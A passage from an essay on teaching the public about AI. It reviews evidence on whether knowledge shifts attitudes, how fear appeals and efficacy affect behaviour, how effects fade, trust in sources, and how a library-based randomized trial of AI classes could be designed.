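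These outcomes don't reliably change together. Menon and Zhang's readers became more worried without wanting new policies, and the ChatGPT users wanted more social policy without becoming more worried about their jobs. An organiser who shows that a course worries or reassures people still needs separate evidence that they learned something or will act.

### Whether knowledge changes opinions

Many people who run information campaigns assume, often without saying so, that public attitudes to science result mainly from missing knowledge and will change once someone supplies it. This assumption is called the deficit model. On this view, people oppose nuclear power or genetic engineering out of ignorance and fear, and would agree with the experts if they understood the science.

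*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea with 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included quiz questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. People who did better on the quiz were slightly more favourable to science, even when the researchers compared people of the same age, gender and education. On average, someone who scored one standard deviation higher was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If attitudes ran from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, that would be 1.6 points.

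The link also depended on the subject. It was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general, close to zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. The strong form of the deficit model can't be right if people who know much more science have almost the same opinion of genetically modified food.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) covered far more of the world, using a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. This later study also found a small positive link between knowledge and favourable views of science, with a coefficient of 0.158. The link was positive everywhere except Morocco. However, the measure of knowledge was crude. One of its three questions asked only whether people had ever heard of a vaccine.

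Neither study shows what a course would do, because someone who already likes science may read more about it, in which case the attitude produces the knowledge. But Sturgis and Allum argued in 2004 that critics of the deficit model had gone too far, because knowledge clearly matters for attitudes, though in more complicated ways than the model assumes.

However, relevant knowledge predicts attitudes better than general knowledge does. In the 40-country study, scores on a general science quiz hardly predicted attitudes to genetically modified food, but scores on a biology quiz predicted them about as well as they predicted attitudes to science in general. By analogy, a course on how neural networks work may have little effect on someone's views about the pace of AI progress if it doesn't cover that topic.

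Knowledge can also make opinions firmer without making them more favourable. Allum and colleagues cite a British study in which well-informed people gave more consistent answers, and another in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology were strongly for or against it. A good course on AI might likewise leave a class more divided about pausing development, with better reasons on each side. A survey that reported only the class average would show no effect.

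Politics can also affect the link between knowledge and support. Sturgis and colleagues cite research on disputed subjects in which the two are correlated in the population as a whole but not among conservatives or religious people. AI regulation has not split Americans that sharply so far. In the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little.

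The best reply to critics of the deficit model is that approval is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a 45-year-old payroll clerk is deciding whether to spend two years training on one company's payroll software. To decide well, she needs to know how fast such software has been changing, and whether she likes AI hardly matters. A small average link between quiz scores and attitudes doesn't show whether teaching her this would improve her decision.

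### Warnings and useful actions

Fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger, work on average, although critics often say they have no effect or make things worse. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons covering almost 20,000 participants. Frightening messages moved intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect that size, about 62% of the people who saw the message would score above the average of those who didn't, compared with 50% if it had no effect. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, found a similar average of 0.29 and identified no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

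Much depends on efficacy, a person's belief that they can take an action and that it will work. A leaflet about tetanus can say that the vaccine is the best protection (response efficacy) and is easy to get (self-efficacy). Bigsby and Albarracín found that frightening messages had more effect when they said that the action works. Adding that people were able to take the action made no clear difference.

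*Sixty years of fear appeal research* concludes instead that self-efficacy matters most. The existing experiments can't settle the disagreement because researchers rarely vary information about self-efficacy on its own. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one suitable study that varied the two kinds of efficacy information independently.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) is the most demanding test. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did, and just six qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was strong (by 0.71). If this holds for AI, frightening people without offering them a useful action would change little, and so would offering an action to people who see no danger. *A meta-analysis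 of fear appeals* (2000) adds that frightened people may instead defend themselves against the message, for example by avoiding the subject.

Six experiments are not many, and the larger reviews also have weaknesses as a guide to AI. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review were about health, and nearly half the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. Many studies measured only intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, but only one checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding frightening material to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

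The subject of the warning seems to matter too. Bigsby and Albarracín found average effects of 0.55 for cancer, 0.52 for a group of topics including vaccines and disease, and only 0.06 for the environment. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the subject may not be the cause. If it is, one plausible reason is that a vaccine protects the person who gets it, while one person giving up a car has almost no effect on the climate.

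Several of the dangers people associate with AI resemble climate change in this respect. The table gives three examples.

| Worry | Possible action | Can one person do it? | Will it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scam call in a relative's cloned voice | Agree on a family password | Yes | Often, if everyone remembers to ask for it |
| Losing an office job to AI | Retrain | With enough time and money | Depends on which jobs remain |
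| AI escaping human control | Write to a member of the legislature | Yes | Nobody knows |

The scam call is the only AI example where a teacher can honestly promise that an action is likely to help. She might get a better response to a warning about jobs if she added that anyone who learns to use AI will be safe, but nobody knows whether that is true. Campaigners against tetanus don't have this problem because they can recommend a vaccine that works.

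Acting together may help workers with problems they can't solve alone. One bookkeeper can't decide how her firm introduces AI, but a staff committee might negotiate six months' notice and paid training. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news about their own occupation made workers more willing to join a union but no more likely to plan to retrain. They may have thought a union was more likely to help, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

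### How quickly the effects fade

Most of the experiments ended a few minutes after the message, when its effect is probably near its largest. Two sets of results suggest how long the effects last. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog still had about two-thirds of their added concern about AI after a month, while Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect of their speeches after about two months.

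These results are easier to reconcile than they look. If people lose a third of an effect every month, then

effect left = first effect × (2/3)^months

By this formula, the largest effect of the speeches, 6.7 points, would shrink to about 3 points after two months and about 0.6 points after six. The second survey was too small to detect a 3-point effect reliably. These figures are only illustrative, because the blog's readers were unusual and had read whole essays. More of the effect might last than the formula gives, because people generally forget quickly at first and more slowly afterwards.

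Some effects may also fade faster than others. A student could forget every date in a lesson but keep the habit of asking how a forecaster defines AGI. Worry may disappear within weeks and return with the next news story. Battiston and colleagues think facts have longer-lasting effects than political speeches, but none of the ten attempts in the table has shown this for facts about AI.

Self-reports are a poor measure of what people have retained. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked largely the same Americans twice in 2026 how much they had heard about AI, and the correlation between their two answers was only 0.56. The amount a person has heard cannot fall, so some of those who gave a lower answer the second time were probably describing how fresh the news felt.

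### Teaching something that changes and that experts dispute

A lesson on tetanus can stay the same for decades. But if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be more than five times higher at the end of a nine-month school year than it was in September. A student who remembers the September figure but not its date may then be worse informed than one who remembers neither. Repeating the lesson with current figures would help with both forgetting and outdated content, but somebody has to pay for each update.

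Disagreement among experts is a deeper problem. Health campaigners can aim to bring the public closer to medical opinion because doctors largely agree about smoking. The deficit model also depends on there being an expert answer to move towards. But AI experts' forecasts are decades apart, so specialists would disagree about whether a course that brought its students' guesses forward by ten years had succeeded.

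A teacher can avoid choosing a side by teaching the range of expert forecasts and the reasons for it, but students may react badly to this as well. Some may pick the expert they already agreed with, and others may decide that nobody knows anything, although rival forecasters agree that AI could have large effects and that governments should track its development. Researchers could find out how common each reaction is by asking students a few weeks later which claims the two sides share.

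Disagreement about AI forecasts also makes it harder to recommend something useful for people to do. Doctors can recommend one vaccine to nearly everyone, but the best advice about a long and expensive degree depends on which AI forecast is right.

### Whom people trust

The people who know most about the newest AI systems usually work for the companies that build them. Others who follow the field closely lead campaigns to restrict AI. Independent testers know less than they would like because they depend on the companies for access, as METR did in its study of Anthropic. In schools, companies may supply both the software and part of the evaluation.

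A claim can be true even if the speaker has a stake in it, and it isn't always clear which claims that stake favors. When the head of an AI company warns of mass unemployment, listeners can't tell from the warning alone whether he is speaking candidly, advertising how powerful his product is or hoping for rules that his smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Trust is limited and uneven in surveys. In the 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, which Stanford HAI summarises, 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

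These questions don't measure whom people would believe about AI's future. Someone might trust a regulator to be fair but think it knows little about next year's models. The same person might believe an engineer's forecast and still not want the engineer's employer to write the rules. Annenberg didn't ask about messengers in its two 2026 surveys either.

A better survey would name several sources, such as an AI company, a university researcher, a trade union, a government agency and a local teacher. It would ask separately whom people would believe about what AI can do today, when it might replace jobs and what the government should do. Even then, the sources people say they trust might not be more likely to persuade them, since naming a more expert source made little difference in Golin and Rauh's experiment.

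Teachers can still reduce the problem by telling students who pays each speaker and looking for statements that people with opposing interests accept. If a company wants a claim about AI's abilities to be true, the claim is more credible when the company's critics have checked and accepted it.

### Leaving preparation to institutions

Many of these difficulties matter less if preparation doesn't depend on what each person knows. People don't need to study their bank's accounts, because deposit insurance protects their savings if the bank fails. A government could prepare for AI in the same way, for example by automatically extending unemployment benefits when a region's unemployment rate passes a set level. It could also fund retraining through employers and plan how job centres would handle a sudden rise in claims.

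None of this requires a warehouse worker to know what a time horizon is, and the benefits would also help people who lost their jobs for other reasons. The evidence on efficacy supports this view, because if individuals have few actions that clearly work, it makes sense to focus on organisations that have more. Information about job risk has not reliably led people to retrain, and a family still has to pay rent while one of them retrains, even if they understand the risk.

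The reply is that voters have to accept the cost before most of them can see the reason for it. They may see extra staff in quiet job centres as waste, and a politician could easily cut a programme that nobody has explained. Voters also have to choose between policies, and Karger and colleagues found that the public's preferences differ from those of experts. The officials who would design these policies also have to learn about AI.

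American surveys suggest that more people want action on AI than have a view on what that action should be. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in spring 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% weren't sure. In a 2025 survey across the 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. Nearly all the rest were unsure.

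The reply is weaker for services that people want anyway, such as good job centres, and stronger for spending on a danger that might never arrive. Even for that spending, voters need to understand the reason rather than the technical detail. To judge an automatic extension of benefits, they have to understand that layoffs could come faster than a legislature can pass a law, and that they might not come at all. This is much less than a course on AI would cover, but an honest explanation would have to say something about how fast AI is advancing and the disagreement over its future.

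### How to test a programme

A programme needs a control group exposed to the same news. If a city had run an AI course in the spring of 2026 and surveyed residents only before and after, it might have mistaken the national rise in opposition to data centres for an effect of the course.

Suppose a region has 80 public libraries that could offer three evening classes on AI's trajectory. Researchers could randomly assign 20 libraries to the classes alone, 20 to free appointments with a careers adviser, 20 to both and 20 to neither. The last group would offer classes on local history, so that attending something couldn't by itself explain a difference. People should sign up for an unnamed evening course before they learn which version their library offers, so that the AI classes don't attract people already interested in AI. Assigning whole libraries would also prevent people in the same room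 from getting different versions.

This design would test for AI what Peters, Ruiter and Kok examined in their six experiments, whether understanding a danger and having something useful to do work better together. The researchers would calculate

extra effect of combining them = (both − appointments only) − (classes only − neither)

If 17% of people took a practical step with both classes and advice appointments, 10% with appointments only, 5% with classes only and 4% with neither, classes would add 7 percentage points for people with appointments and 1 point for people without them. The extra effect of combining the two would be the difference, 6 points, and the region should then offer them together.

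To measure understanding, the researchers could ask for forecasts about the next six months and score them once the answers are known. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so students would have to score lower than both 0.25 and the control group.

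If every forecasting question is about AI's abilities, a class that had merely become more excitable would score well in a year of fast progress. The questions should also cover what employers, courts and legislatures will do, and include several events that probably won't happen. The researchers should ask people to explain why two published forecasts differ. Someone who doesn't know which library each person attended should mark the answers.

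The follow-up should come at least six months after the last class. Some participants should take the test only then, to rule out gains from practice. If the researchers can't reach many of those who dropped out, they should report this, since the people who stay in touch are likely to have enjoyed the classes.

To measure behaviour, the researchers should use records rather than what people say they will do. They could count how many people enrolled in training or changed a course, and how many small employers wrote rules for using AI. They should also look at who acted. Plumbers who rush to retrain might be panicking, since AI has barely affected their work. A nurse who looked at the evidence and changed nothing might have learned a lot. The researchers could interpret these choices better by asking people to write down their reasons when they act or decide not to.

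The control libraries could get the AI classes a year later. The figures would need updating by then, so the researchers could use the second round to check whether the classes still worked with new content.
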